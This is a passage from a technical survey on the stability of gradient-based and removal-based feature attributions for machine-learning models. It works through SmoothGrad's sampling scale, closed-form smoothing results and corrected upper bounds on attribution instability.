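With two units, the attribution can also change while the output stays the same. In the one-unit model, the step that changes the gradient most also changes the prediction most. In deeper networks, these two steps can point in different directions. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the directions for 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and described them as orthogonal. They also found attributions more robust on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, as expected from the argument about dimension, but they used different networks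 for the two collections, so image size may not be the only cause.

### Defect or correct information?

Researchers disagree about whether such changes count against the attribution. Dombrowski and colleagues called the changes they found disconcerting. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, give the usual reason for objecting to them, which is that users apply an explanation to similar inputs. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, go further and make stability under small input changes an axiom of reliable explanation.

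Ghorbani and colleagues, who did much to publicise the problem, argued that a large difference between the maps for two inputs shows that the network itself is fragile, not that the attribution methods are broken. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each input.

For the exact gradient of a smooth function, this reply is correct but incomplete. The difference between P and Q is not measurement error, and any scores that agreed at both inputs would be wrong for at least one of them. Sengupta and colleagues prove a similar result for models whose output jumps under arbitrarily small changes of the input. An explanation that tracks such a model locally must jump too, so it cannot satisfy their stability axiom. They suggest either smoothing the model or measuring stability away from the jumps. Their theorem concerns discontinuous outputs, but the triangle inequality leads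 to the same conflict on smooth functions once L and ε are fixed in advance.

Comparing outputs does not show whether a change in the attribution comes from the model or from the explanation method. Subhash and colleagues distinguish the sensitivity of the model, meaning how fast its output changes, from the sensitivity of the explanation. They accept that a faithful explanation of a fast-changing function may have to change fast, but add that an explanation can also change more than the model does, and give the noisy gradients of neural networks as an example. However, the output is the same at P and Q and the gradients still have to differ, so an unchanged output is no evidence that the attribution should have stayed the same.

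A second argument for accepting change concerns recourse, or advice on how to alter an input to get a different decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some continuous functions, no attribution method can both provide recourse and vary continuously with the input. For example, suppose a model with one feature accepts applicants when f(x) = x² − 1 is at least 0, and applicants can change x by at most 1. An applicant at −0.1 can be accepted only by lowering x, and an applicant at 0.1 only by raising it, so a useful attribution score is negative just below zero and positive just above it. If the score is continuous, it must be zero at x = 0, where it gives no advice even though the applicant could succeed by moving in either direction.

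The curvature here is only 2, so the conflict can occur even when the function is not strongly curved. The gradient, 2x, gives the right direction everywhere except at zero. The paper constructs further counterexamples analytically for SmoothGrad and experimentally for both LIME and SmoothGrad.

Local scores can be robust without being faithful, as the constant scores (0.6, 0.6) show. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a robust interpretation should help uncover the model's actual reasoning, because a claim that fails on slightly different inputs may reflect noise. But they are writing about interpretability in general, where the claim may concern a mechanism inside the model. A claim about the whole function can be both robust and true. For example, "each feature's slope is ten times the other feature's value" holds at every input,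 including P and Q, although the scores it implies change with the input.

Correct local information can also be of little use. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) point out that real data usually occupy a small part of the input space. Training fixes the model's behaviour only along that part, so the slopes in all other directions can take almost any value. They proved that for any smooth classifier there is another with the same outputs on all the data and nearly arbitrary gradients.

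Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by gender, income and tax paid, where tax is always 0.4 times income. The weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) show that gender dominates the decision. Adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score changes nothing for any real applicant, since the bracket is always zero, but the weights become (0.9, 400.1, −1000) and gender appears negligible. The new score is linear, so its gradient is exact and constant, but it still hides the discrimination. Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data, which gives (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both sets of weights.

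The same doubt applies to the manipulated photographs. Adding a pattern that no camera would produce may move the image into a region where training did not determine the network's gradient. The gradient there correctly describes the network, but perhaps not how it responds to photographs.

How seriously to take the charge of a defect also depends on the size of the input change the reader cares about. Sarpong and Commey argue that the tension is between faithfulness at the point and faithfulness averaged over a neighbourhood, and that stability and faithfulness are not strictly opposed. At A in one example function, the gradient correctly shows that lowering the second feature raises the output, but the gain is never more than 0.046 and disappears once the step reaches 0.1. A reader interested in larger steps loses little if the attribution leaves this out. At P in the other function, feature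 2 has five times the effect of feature 1 for single-feature steps of any length, so an attribution that hides the switch between P and Q also misleads a reader interested in larger steps.

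## How different kinds of curvature respond to the sampling scale

In exact calculations for several common kinds of function, a larger sampling scale σ makes SmoothGrad attributions more stable on waves and steep boundaries, adds no stability on quadratic and cubic functions, and makes attributions less stable on an exponential. Writers on SmoothGrad usually present σ more generally as a control for stability. Sarpong and Commey describe a trade-off between locality and stability. Zhou and colleagues smoothed a ragged step function with Gaussians of several widths and concluded that a larger width gives a smoother result.

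### Five functions with exact answers

All the calculations here assume unlimited samples, so SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the same scores, E[∇f(x + σz)]. This average rarely has a simple formula, but Mobahi (2016), in *Closed Form for Some Gaussian Convolutions*, lists formulas for polynomials, sines and cosines, among other functions. *Gaussian Variational Schemes on Bounded and Unbounded Domains* (2024) gives the formula for sin(kx) with any k.

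In the table, Φ is the distribution function of a standard Gaussian variable, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its slope is φ, and κ stands for k/√(1 + k²σ²). Setting σ to zero in the second column gives the plain gradient.

| Function | Attribution at scale σ | Rate of change with x | Effect of a larger σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½xᵀHx + b·x | Hx + b | H | None |
| x³ | 3x² + 3σ² | 6x | More bias, same stability |
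| exp(x) | exp(x + σ²/2) | exp(x + σ²/2) | More bias, less stability |
| sin(kx) | k exp(−k²σ²/2) cos(kx) | At most k² exp(−k²σ²/2) | More bias, more stability |
| Φ(kx) | κφ(κx) | At most 0.242κ² | More bias, more stability |

The first row extends the earlier result for x² to every quadratic. For example, 10x₁x₂ has a stability constant of 10 at every σ.

For the cubic, the noise adds 3σ² to the score at every input. The gradient is 3 at x = 1 and 3.63 at x = 1.1. With σ = 2, the scores are 15 and 15.63, which are far from the true slopes but still differ by exactly 0.63. Their ratio falls from 1.21 to 1.04, so a display of relative scores would look more stable, but only because the same large error dominates both. The result extends to every cubic polynomial in any number of features, because its third derivatives are constant and the bias is therefore the same vector everywhere.

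The exponential rises more on one side of x than it falls on the other, so averaging inflates its slope. At σ = 1, all scores and the differences between them are 65 per cent too large. At σ = 2, they are 7.4 times their correct size.

The curvature of the cubic and the exponential has no upper limit, so their stability constant L is infinite at every σ, and the table gives the local rate instead. If a function's curvature is bounded, any average of its Hessians stays within the same bound, so smoothing cannot raise L. Smoothing can still raise the local rate at an input near a more strongly curved region.

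A sine wave responds as the usual account predicts. The response depends on σ relative to the wavelength, 2π/k. Noise with a σ of a quarter of a wavelength reduces the wave's slope to 29 per cent of its original value, and a σ of half a wavelength reduces it to 0.7 per cent.

The curve Φ(kx) is a simple model of a classifier's decision boundary, with k as its steepness. Its formula follows from a short argument:

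1. Φ(kx) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable W is at most kx.
2. Adding noise σz to x turns this into the probability that W − kσz is at most kx.
3. W − kσz is also Gaussian, with variance 1 + k²σ², so the probability is Φ(kx/√(1 + k²σ²)).

With k = 100 and σ = 0.1, the steepness falls from 100 to 9.95 and the stability constant from 2,420 to 24. The bias is also large, since the slope at the centre of the boundary drops from 39.9 to 4.0 and an input at x = 0.1, where the model is practically flat, has a score of 2.4. Once kσ is well above 1, the smoothed steepness κ is close to 1/σ whatever the value of k. A model ten times as steep would produce almost the same scores, so the attribution no longer indicates how sharp the boundary is.

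### What the higher derivatives predict

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expanded SmoothGrad in powers of σ. For one feature the series is

a(x) = f′(x) + (σ²/2) f‴(x) + (σ⁴/8) f⁽⁵⁾(x) + …

The odd powers of σ drop out because the noise is symmetric. The remaining series explains most of the results in the table. The third derivative of a quadratic is zero, and that of x³ is the constant 6. Every higher derivative of exp(x) equals its slope, so each term adds to the score. For sin(kx), the third derivative is −k² times the slope, so the first correction has the opposite sign to the gradient.

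Differentiating the series gives a test for stability. When σ is small, smoothing slows the change in the attribution where the second and fourth derivatives of f have opposite signs and speeds it up where they have the same sign.

Seo and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth", because they found no smoothing term in the series. They are right that the noise adds no stability for quadratics and cubics, but the conclusion fails for waves, where the smoothing comes from the sum of the series and not from any single term. With k = 100 and σ = 0.03, the series multiplies the gradient by 1 − 4.5 + 10.1 − 15.2 + 17.1 − …, which sums to 0.011. Stopping after the first correction would give −3.5, which has the wrong sign.

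For the steep boundary, the series at x = 0 does not converge once kσ exceeds 1, although the average itself is well behaved. Seo and colleagues did not test their formula on networks, because it needs high-order derivatives in every combination of features.

### A ripple on a bowl

Real models mix several kinds of curvature, and σ then affects each part separately. Take a bowl with a fine ripple on it:

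f(x) = x²/2 + 0.01 sin(100x)

The attribution is x + exp(−5000σ²) cos(100x), and its stability constant is 1 + 100 exp(−5000σ²).

| σ | Share of the ripple's slope left | Largest gap from the gradient | Stability constant L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 60.7% | 0.39 | 61.7 |
| 0.02 | 13.5% | 0.86 | 14.5 |
| 0.03 | 1.1% | 0.99 | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | Below 0.001% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Almost all of the improvement comes before σ reaches 0.03, about half the ripple's wavelength of 0.063. After that, only the bowl's curvature of 1 remains, and no σ can reduce it, so two inputs that are 1 apart will always receive scores about 1 apart.

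The gradient is 1 at x = 0 and −0.97 at x = 0.031, while the smoothed scores at σ = 0.03 are 0.011 and 0.020. Smoothing out the ripple loses little for larger steps, because the ripple moves the output by at most 0.02 from peak to trough, while a step of more than 0.2 from the bottom of the bowl raises the bowl's part of the output by more than 0.02. For steps of a few hundredths or less, however, the smoothed scores leave out most of the change in the model's output.

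When the function is exp(x) instead of the bowl, an intermediate σ works best. Near x = 0, the largest rate of change falls from about 101 to about 1.0 at σ = 0.05, then rises to 1.65 at σ = 1 and 7.4 at σ = 2. An analyst who kept increasing σ to make the attribution more stable would eventually make it less stable.

With many features, the shape of the curved region matters as well. Mobahi proves that if f depends on the input only through one weighted sum w·x, noise of scale σ acts on it like one-dimensional noise of scale σ‖w‖. The ripple sin(w·x) therefore keeps the fraction exp(−σ²‖w‖²/2) of its height, however many features there are. A bump confined in every direction behaves differently. If its width is δ and the model has d features, smoothing multiplies its height by

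(δ/√(δ² + σ²))ᵈ

When σ equals δ, this fraction is one half for two features and less than 10⁻¹⁵ for a hundred. A ridge of the same width that runs straight through the input space keeps 71 per cent of its height in both cases. So the same σ can remove almost all of one curved structure and leave most of another.

### The scale as a choice of frequencies

The sine formula applies to any sum of waves, which is the basis of the analysis in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. Taking the gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency k, and Gaussian noise multiplies it by exp(−k²σ²/2). Together they act as a band-pass filter, because k exp(−k²σ²/2) is small for both slow waves and very fast ones. The filter peaks at k = 1/σ, which is a wavelength of about 6.3σ. Relative to their amplitude, waves about 0.63 long contribute most at σ = 0.1, and waves about 0.063 long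 contribute most at σ = 0.01.

Changing σ can therefore change which feature ranks first. At the origin, sin(10x₁) + sin(40x₂) has the gradient (10, 40). The order switches at σ = 0.043, and at σ = 0.05 the attribution is (8.8, 5.4). Neither ranking is a sampling error. The order switches because the second feature has the steeper slope at the origin, but its effect reverses over a shorter distance.

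The effect also depends on the shape of the noise. Gaussian noise shrinks the slope of a single wave but never reverses its sign. Uniform noise can reverse the sign, and it multiplies the slope by −0.21 if it extends three quarters of a wavelength to each side. The paper makes a similar point about Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients evenly along a line from a baseline input to x, so the sign of a score can depend on how far the averaging extends.

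The paper gives the filter as ω² exp(−8π²σ²ω²). This looks different partly because ω is measured in cycles per unit, so k = 2πω. In terms of k, the exponent is −2k²σ², four times the exponent for plain SmoothGrad. The rest of the difference arises because the paper's formula is for a variant that squares each gradient before averaging.

For that variant the formula is not correct in general. The derivation equates the average of squared slopes around one input with the total energy of a smoothed gradient over the whole input space. A single wave is enough to show the problem. From Mobahi's entry for cos², the average squared slope of sin(kx) is

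(k²/2) [1 + exp(−2k²σ²) cos(2kx)]

The factor exp(−2k²σ²) appears only in the second term, so the first term, k²/2, is the same at every σ. For the ripple on the bowl at x = 0 and σ = 0.03, averaging the squared slopes gives 0.50, while plain SmoothGrad gives 0.011. The squared score becomes stable because it no longer depends on the position within the ripple, but it still includes the ripple's contribution. It also loses the sign of the slope.

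To address rankings that depend on σ, the paper also proposes either matching the filter to the model's frequencies or averaging the squared scores over all σ from 0 to 1. Both may be useful in practice, but the derivation does not justify them.

The frequency view is also limited because it assumes that the absolute value of f has a finite integral, which excludes quadratics, cubics and exponentials. Formally, exp(x) behaves like a wave with k² = −1, so the factor that damps a wave instead increases the slope of exp(x). Noise does suppress high frequencies, but this result does not cover the functions on which a larger σ fails to help.

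Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much SmoothGrad smooths the maps of real image networks. They computed the average spatial frequency of each map, which is high when scores differ sharply between neighbouring pixels, and averaged it over 1,000 images. In units of 10⁻⁴, the results were:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
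|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 |
| Same design with softplus, β = 0.9 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 |
| ViT-B16, a vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 |

SmoothGrad lowered the frequency by 27 per cent on the ReLU network but by only 3 per cent on the otherwise identical network with soft units. This fits the calculations, since noise can remove fine structure only if the model has it. SmoothGrad made almost no difference on the transformer.

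These frequencies describe variation across the pixels of a map, whereas k describes how the output varies as a feature's value changes. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two with a theorem for images, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but it concerns only the high frequencies in each spectrum. They also use the change in average frequency to measure how far SmoothGrad departs from the gradient. Two very different maps can have the same average frequency, so the small change on the transformer does not prove that the scores stayed the same. *DAVE* (2026), a method designed for vision transformers, still uses Gaussian averaging as a filter, but averages a linear transformation derived from the network instead of the raw gradient.

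### Tests on synthetic functions

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, tested whether changing σ really exchanges faithfulness for stability. They used functions with three features on a grid of 100 values per feature between −5 and 5, which makes a million inputs. Most of the functions add up the same expression for each feature:

- **Polynomial:** x³, alone or with added products of three features.
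- **Periodic:** sin(x).
- **Quasi-periodic:** x + sin(3x), x²/10 + sin(3x), and sin(exp(x/10)) with and without a linear term.
- **Exponential:** exp(x).

They ran SmoothGrad and LIME at several widths and computed two losses. The faithfulness loss sums the squared distances between the scores and the gradient. The robustness loss sums the squared distances between the scores of all pairs of inputs, weighting every pair equally, even if the two inputs lie in opposite corners of the grid.

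On the cubic function, the width had no effect on SmoothGrad's robustness loss, but a larger width made the scores less faithful. Tadesse and colleagues note that earlier work defined robustness by the Lipschitz constant, and suggest that the findings of that work may not carry over to other definitions. The definition makes no difference on this function, because the noise adds 3σ² to every score and so leaves the differences between scores at different inputs unchanged, however far apart the inputs are. The products of three features raise this bias to 12σ² per score with three features, and to 33σ² with the ten features of a further experiment, but it is still the same at every input.

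On other functions, the definition of robustness matters much more. With equal weights, the robustness loss is proportional to the variance of the scores over the whole grid. For the ripple on the bowl, with x between −5 and 5, raising σ from 0 to 0.03 cuts the stability constant by 98 per cent but this variance by only 6 per cent, from 8.83 to 8.33. Nearly all the variance comes from the bowl, whose slope changes gradually from −5 to 5. A high equal-weight robustness loss therefore does not show that small steps in x change the attribution sharply.

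On the exponential function, larger widths could make both losses worse. The formula predicts this because smoothing multiplies the robustness loss by exp(σ²), which is about 2.7 at σ = 1 and about 8,100 at σ = 3.

Both losses could also get worse on sin(exp(x/10)), even though it is built from a sine. The function completes only about a sixth of a wave between −5 and 5, so there are no full oscillations to average out. The waves get steeper to the right of the grid, and wide noise samples them. At σ = 2, the score at x = 5 is −0.028 where the true slope is −0.013, while the score at x = −5 stays close to the true slope of 0.050. The scores at the two ends of the grid are therefore further apart than the true slopes.

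The equivalence with SmoothGrad does not apply to the LIME results, because Tadesse and colleagues write LIME's linear model without an intercept. The fitted line therefore has to pass through the origin, so for x³ at a very small width the model returns x² instead of the gradient 3x². Tadesse and colleagues use the failures of both methods to argue for choosing scores by optimising the two losses directly.

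Noise also often pushes photographs beyond the data. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) set σ to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and drew 50 noisy copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet images. About 12.6 per cent of the noisy pixel values fell outside the possible range, and this happened with every image. In such cases, SmoothGrad's average includes the model's gradients at inputs that no photograph could produce.

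Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each feature its own σ, proportional to the feature's distance from the nearer end of its range. At the recommended setting, σ is that distance divided by 2.24. This keeps most samples within range, but σ now varies with the input, and so does the bias. For x³ on the range from 0 to 1, the gradients at 0.1 and 0.5 differ by 0.72. SmoothGrad preserves this difference at any fixed σ, whereas AdaptGrad increases it to 0.86.

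## Upper limits on instability at each sampling scale

Few trained models have a formula simple enough to smooth exactly. One can still find an upper limit on the stability constant L from an upper limit G on the length of the model's gradient, β on its curvature or B on the absolute value of its output, each valid over the whole input space. These numbers give different limits on L, and which one is lowest depends on the sampling scale σ. All the limits for SmoothGrad and C-LIME assume unlimited samples, so they apply to both methods.

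Agarwal and colleagues published a limit based on G, but its constant is too small. The corrections and derivations below are original unless a source is named.

### The published theorem and its proof

Theorem 2 of Agarwal and colleagues concerns any function whose gradient is never longer than G. It gives the stability constant of SmoothGrad and C-LIME as

L = G/(2σ)

Doubling σ would therefore halve the largest possible instability, whatever the number of features. The proof compares the gradients that SmoothGrad samples around x with those that it samples around x′:

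1. Let p and p′ be the distributions of the two sets of gradients. The difference between their averages is the integral of g(p(g) − p′(g)) over all gradients g. No g is longer than G, so this difference is at most G∫|p − p′|.
2. The proof equates the integral ∫|p − p′| with the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.
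3. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √(KL/2). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.
4. Applying one function to two random variables cannot increase their divergence. The KL of the gradients is therefore at most the KL of the sampled inputs, which for two Gaussians of scale σ is ‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²).
5. √(KL/2) is then at most ‖x − x′‖/(2σ), and multiplying by G gives the theorem.

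Step 2, which comes from Lemma 5 of the paper's appendix, omits a factor of 2. The integral ∫|p − p′| is always twice the total variation. Total variation is a gap between two probabilities, so it never exceeds 1, whereas the integral reaches 2 when the distributions do not overlap. With the factor restored, the rest of the proof is sound and gives L ≤ G/σ.

The slip would do no harm if the other steps were loose enough to make up for it, but they are not. Take the wave

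f(x) = Gσ sin(x/σ)

The function Gσ sin(x/σ) has slope G cos(x/σ), which never exceeds G. Smoothing at scale σ multiplies the slope by exp(−1/2), or 0.607, so the attribution is 0.607·G cos(x/σ) and its stability constant is 0.607·G/σ. With G = 1 and σ = 0.1, the attribution drops from 0.061 at x = 0.147 to −0.060 at x = 0.167. This change of 0.121 over a distance of 0.02 exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.100.

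### The sharp limit for a known slope

Pinsker's inequality is unnecessary here, because the total variation distance between two Gaussians of equal scale has an exact formula. If Z is a standard Gaussian variable, the distance is the probability that |Z| is at most ‖x − x′‖/(2σ). Therefore

‖a(x) − a(x′)‖ ≤ 2G · P( |Z| ≤ ‖x − x′‖/(2σ) )

For distant inputs the right-hand side approaches 2G, the gap between two gradients of length G that point in opposite directions. For nearby inputs it is almost proportional to the distance. The density of Z is never more than 0.399, which gives

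L ≤ √(2/π) · G/σ ≈ 0.798 · G/σ

No constant smaller than 0.798 works for every function, because G|x| reaches the limit. Its gradient is −G to the left of zero and G to the right, so its smoothed slope changes at a rate of 0.798·G/σ at zero. A network with two ReLU units can compute this function. Rounding off the corner tightly enough gives a twice-differentiable function that comes arbitrarily close to the limit.

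The same result appears in optimisation research, where researchers average a function over noise because smooth functions are easier to minimise. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) proves that the gradient of a function smoothed with Gaussian noise has a stability constant of at most G/σ. The proof gives 2G/(σ√(2π)), or 0.798·G/σ, before rounding up, and the paper shows that an absolute-value function attains this unrounded bound. The paper states the result for convex functions, but the argument uses only the limit on the gradient's length, so it also covers neural networks.

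A related lemma comes from work on protecting classifiers against adversarial inputs. *GREAT Score* (2023) cites lecture notes for the result that a function with values between 0 and 1, when averaged over Gaussian noise, has a slope of at most 0.798/σ. That constant is twice as large as necessary for this range, but it is exact for values between −1 and 1. Applying the lemma to the slope of f in any one direction, divided by G, gives the sharp limit on L.

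Other published bounds are much weaker. *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)* (2023) derives a bound that equals √d·G/σ when its noise is expressed in terms of σ. The factor √d appears because the proof uses the full length of the noise vector, although only the component along the step matters. For a colour image with 150,528 features, this bound is 486 times the sharp bound.

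The sharp limit does not depend on the number of features, d, and Agarwal and colleagues point out the same property in their version. However, the typical length of the noise vector, σ√d, grows with d. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* also treats noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius u, for which the bound is G√d/u. Setting u to σ√d gives G/σ again. The guarantee is therefore independent of d only because the samples move further away as features are added. At a fixed sampling distance, it weakens in proportion to √d.

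For C-LIME with distance weights, the limit must use the effective scale s instead of the nominal scale σ. In the earlier example, where σ and the kernel width are both 0.1, s is 0.058, so the limit rises from 8.0·G to 13.8·G.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested stability on their three classification tasks. They compared each test input with ten neighbours, made by adding noise of standard deviation 0.1 to every feature, and recorded the largest L1 distance between the attributions. With σ = 1, the average distance fell towards zero as the number of samples grew, and SmoothGrad levelled off at about 200 samples. The plots show distances rather than ratios to G/σ, so readers cannot use them to distinguish a constant of 0.5 from one of 0.798.

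On the bankruptcy data, both methods needed fewer samples to become stable when σ was small, although the theoretical limit is then higher. These results are consistent because the limit is set by the worst function with a given G, and a small network with ELU units may be far from that worst case. The network's true L may then hardly depend on σ, while narrower sampling reduces the random scatter between runs.

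### Limits from the curvature and from the output

Because smoothing cannot raise the largest curvature, L ≤ β at every σ, and quadratics such as βx²/2 attain this limit.

The limit from the output range requires two derivatives to be moved from f to the Gaussian density. For any direction of unit length, the rate at which the attribution's component in that direction changes is then

E[ f(x + σz)(Z² − 1) ] / σ²

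where Z is the component of the noise z in that direction. If |f| ≤ B, the rate is at most B·E|Z² − 1|/σ². The average of |Z² − 1| is 4φ(1), where φ is the standard Gaussian density, and therefore

L ≤ 4φ(1) · B/σ² ≈ 0.968 · B/σ²

The worst function equals −B within σ of zero and B farther away. It has jumps, but smooth functions can come arbitrarily close to it. If f is a probability, subtracting ½ puts its values between −½ and ½ without changing any score, so B is ½ and the limit is 0.484/σ².

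*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* gives an upper limit of 2B/σ² for SmoothGrad. The proof starts from the same formula but bounds the Z² term and the constant term separately, by B/σ² each, even though they partly cancel. The resulting limit is correct but about twice as large as necessary, or about four times as large for a probability with B taken as 1.

The choice of limit can matter a great deal when the decision boundary is steep. For Φ(100x) at σ = 0.1, the exact stability constant is 24. The limit from β is 2,420. G is 39.9, which gives a limit of 318. The limit from the output range is 48, twice the true value. For a very confident classifier, the tightest limit may therefore come from the fact that probabilities lie between 0 and 1. This does not help an analyst explaining the scores before the final softmax layer, because those scores usually have no upper limit.

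*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* also compares SmoothGrad with the plain gradient, but this argument is weaker. According to its Theorem 1, the gradient's stability constant is at most proportional to the model's steepness, G. The proof ends with the bound 2G/‖x − x\*‖, where x\* is the nearby input at which the ratio of changes is largest, but x\* can be arbitrarily close to x. For example, the functions (G/k) sin(kx) all have slopes of at most G, but the stability constant of their gradient is Gk, which grows without limit as k increases.

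The paper then considers a ball of radius δ around the input and takes G to be the steepest slope inside it. According to its Proposition 2, SmoothGrad's upper bound is lower than the gradient's if σ exceeds √(δB/G). This does not make SmoothGrad more stable. One counterexample is the ramp that equals x between −1 and 1 and stays constant outside that range, with δ = 0.1, where the condition is σ > 0.32. At x = 0.5, the gradient is 1 throughout the ball, so it is perfectly stable. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 gives 0.84 at x = 0.5 and 0.79 at x = 0.6, because its samples reach the flat part of the ramp.

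Smoothing did make attributions more stable in the paper's experiments on real networks. The team attacked a ResNet-50's attributions for 1,000 ImageNet images and combined the resulting changes in direction over four attack strengths. When the attack targeted the highest-scoring pixels, this measure was 0.93 for the gradient and 0.49 for SmoothGrad, whose noise was 20 per cent of each image's pixel range. On CIFAR-10, with 10 per cent noise and a smaller network, the values were closer, at 0.70 and 0.62. Wider noise may explain part of the larger gain on ImageNet, but the images and networks also differed.

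### When slope and curvature are both known

The limit from β does not fall as σ grows, and the limit from G becomes infinite as σ approaches zero. Taking the lower of the two is valid, but a single formula does better:

1. Pick a direction of unit length and hold the noise in all other directions fixed. Let h(t) be the slope of f in the chosen direction after a move of t along it. By Stein's lemma, the attribution's component in that direction changes at the rate E[h(σZ)Z]/σ.
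2. Z and −Z are equally likely, so any part of h that is the same at t and −t cancels. Only the odd part, ½(h(t) − h(−t)), contributes.
3. The odd part is at most G, because neither slope exceeds G. It is also at most β|t|, because the two points are 2|t| apart. It can therefore never exceed the smaller of β|t| and G.
4. In the worst case, the odd part rises at the rate β until it reaches G and then stays there. Applying Stein's lemma again turns the average in step 1 into the average slope of this ramp, which is β when |σZ| is below G/β and zero otherwise.

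The Hessian of f_σ is symmetric, so its largest curvature always occurs in a single direction and the result applies to the whole attribution:

L ≤ β · P( |Z| ≤ G/(βσ) )

The bound is exact, because the Huber function attains it at x = 0. This function equals βx²/2 for |x| ≤ G/β and continues in straight lines of slope ±G beyond that. Its second derivative jumps where the parabola meets the lines, but those two points can be smoothed with an arbitrarily small change in L.

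The table gives the limits for G = 1 and β = 10.

| σ | Published constant, G/(2σ) | Sharp limit from G alone | Exact worst case from G and β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 79.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 16.0 | 9.54 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 7.98 | 6.83 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.99 | 3.83 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.798 | 0.797 |

The crossover between the two regimes is around σ = G/β, here 0.1. This is the distance over which the slope climbs from zero to G at maximum curvature. Narrower noise mostly stays on the curved part of the worst function, where smoothing has no effect. At half the crossover scale, the worst case is still 95 per cent of β. It falls to 68 per cent at the crossover and to 50 per cent at about σ = 1.5·G/β. At much larger scales the curvature no longer matters, and the limit is 0.798·G/σ.

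The published constant is of little use on either side of the crossover. It holds for every function with these values of G and β only if σ is below about 0.53·G/β, and in that range it is at least 0.94·β, so it improves on the simpler bound L ≤ β by at most about 6%. At larger scales, where a limit based on slope would be informative, L exceeds the constant for some functions.

Adding a linear function to f adds the same vector to every attribution and leaves L unchanged, so one can remove any linear part before measuring G. In the wave function 2x₁ + 0.1 cos(20x₂), removing 2x₁ lowers G from 2.83 to 2, and β is 40, so the crossover scale is 0.05. At that scale the worst case is 27.3 and the true constant is 24.3. At σ = 0.1 the worst case is 15.3, but the true constant is only 5.4. As σ grows, the slopes of a wave cancel much faster than those on either side of a single corner, and G and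 β alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

### Functions and models without a guarantee

A quadratic has no limit that falls with σ, because its gradient grows without bound and so neither G nor B is finite. The only remaining limit is β. Cubics and exponentials have no finite G, B or β.

A real model may look quadratic only within some region and flatten out or straighten beyond it. The formula then indicates roughly how wide the noise must be. If f is 5x² between −1 and 1 and continues in straight lines, β and G are both 10, so the crossover scale is 1, the half-width of the curved region. At σ = 0.1, smoothing still guarantees only L ≤ 10.

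ReLU networks have bounded slopes, but their kinks rule out a finite β, so only the limits from G and B apply. Softplus networks have finite values for both G and β.

G and β are difficult to find for a large network. Multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices gives an upper limit on G, but it may be far above the network's steepest slope. Overestimating G or β keeps the limit on L valid and only makes it looser. An overestimate matters more for the crossover scale, G/β, because it is a ratio. If the estimate of β is ten times too high and that of G is correct, G/β comes out ten times too small, and an analyst could choose a σ that provides almost no smoothing.

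### Methods that remove features

Some attribution methods need no limit on curvature. They run the model with some of the features removed, usually by replacing them with baseline values or values from other data, and score each feature by the effect on the output. The simplest, leave-one-out, subtracts the output without feature i from the output with all features present. Shapley values, which the SHAP software estimates, average such differences over all sets of the other features. RISE, a method for images, averages the output over random sets of features that include feature i.

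Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove stability limits for the whole family. The argument is easiest to follow for leave-one-out. If the input moves a distance D, each of the two outputs changes by at most G·D, so their difference changes by at most 2G·D. Across d features, the attribution vector changes by at most

2√d · G · D

Shapley values have the same limit. The limit for RISE is half as large, because each score is an average of outputs rather than of differences. Lin and colleagues also prove that the factor 2√d is the same for every rule that combines the outputs linearly and always keeps a score between the feature's smallest and largest effect. Therefore, only a smaller G can improve the guarantee, not a different way of averaging.

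Curvature is absent because these scores are changes in output, whereas SmoothGrad's scores are slopes. Dividing a change in output by the length of the step that caused it makes the two comparable. For a single feature and a fixed step r, the score (f(x + r) − f(x))/r has a stability constant of at most 2G/r. This has the same form as SmoothGrad's 0.798·G/σ because both scores are average slopes over a range of inputs. A removal method has no fixed r, because the step to the baseline depends on the input.

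The product function 10x₁x₂ shows that scores can be this stable even when the slopes change. At both P = (0.10, 0.02) and Q = (0.02, 0.10), leave-one-out with a baseline of zero gives each feature a score of 0.02, since setting either one to zero removes the whole output. The slopes for the two features, however, swap between P and Q. The scores correctly describe what happens when a feature is set to zero, but a user cannot tell from them which feature to raise slightly. The general guarantee gives no bound for this function either, because the function has no finite G.

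How a method fills in the missing features can weaken the guarantee. If it draws them from their distribution given the remaining features, that distribution can shift when the input moves. Lin and colleagues then replace G with G + 2BM, where B bounds the size of the model's output and M measures how fast the distribution can shift. They give a formula for M when the features are Gaussian. For two features with variance one and a correlation of 0.99, M is about 5, which adds about 10 to G if the model's outputs go up to 1. M is zero when the features are independent.

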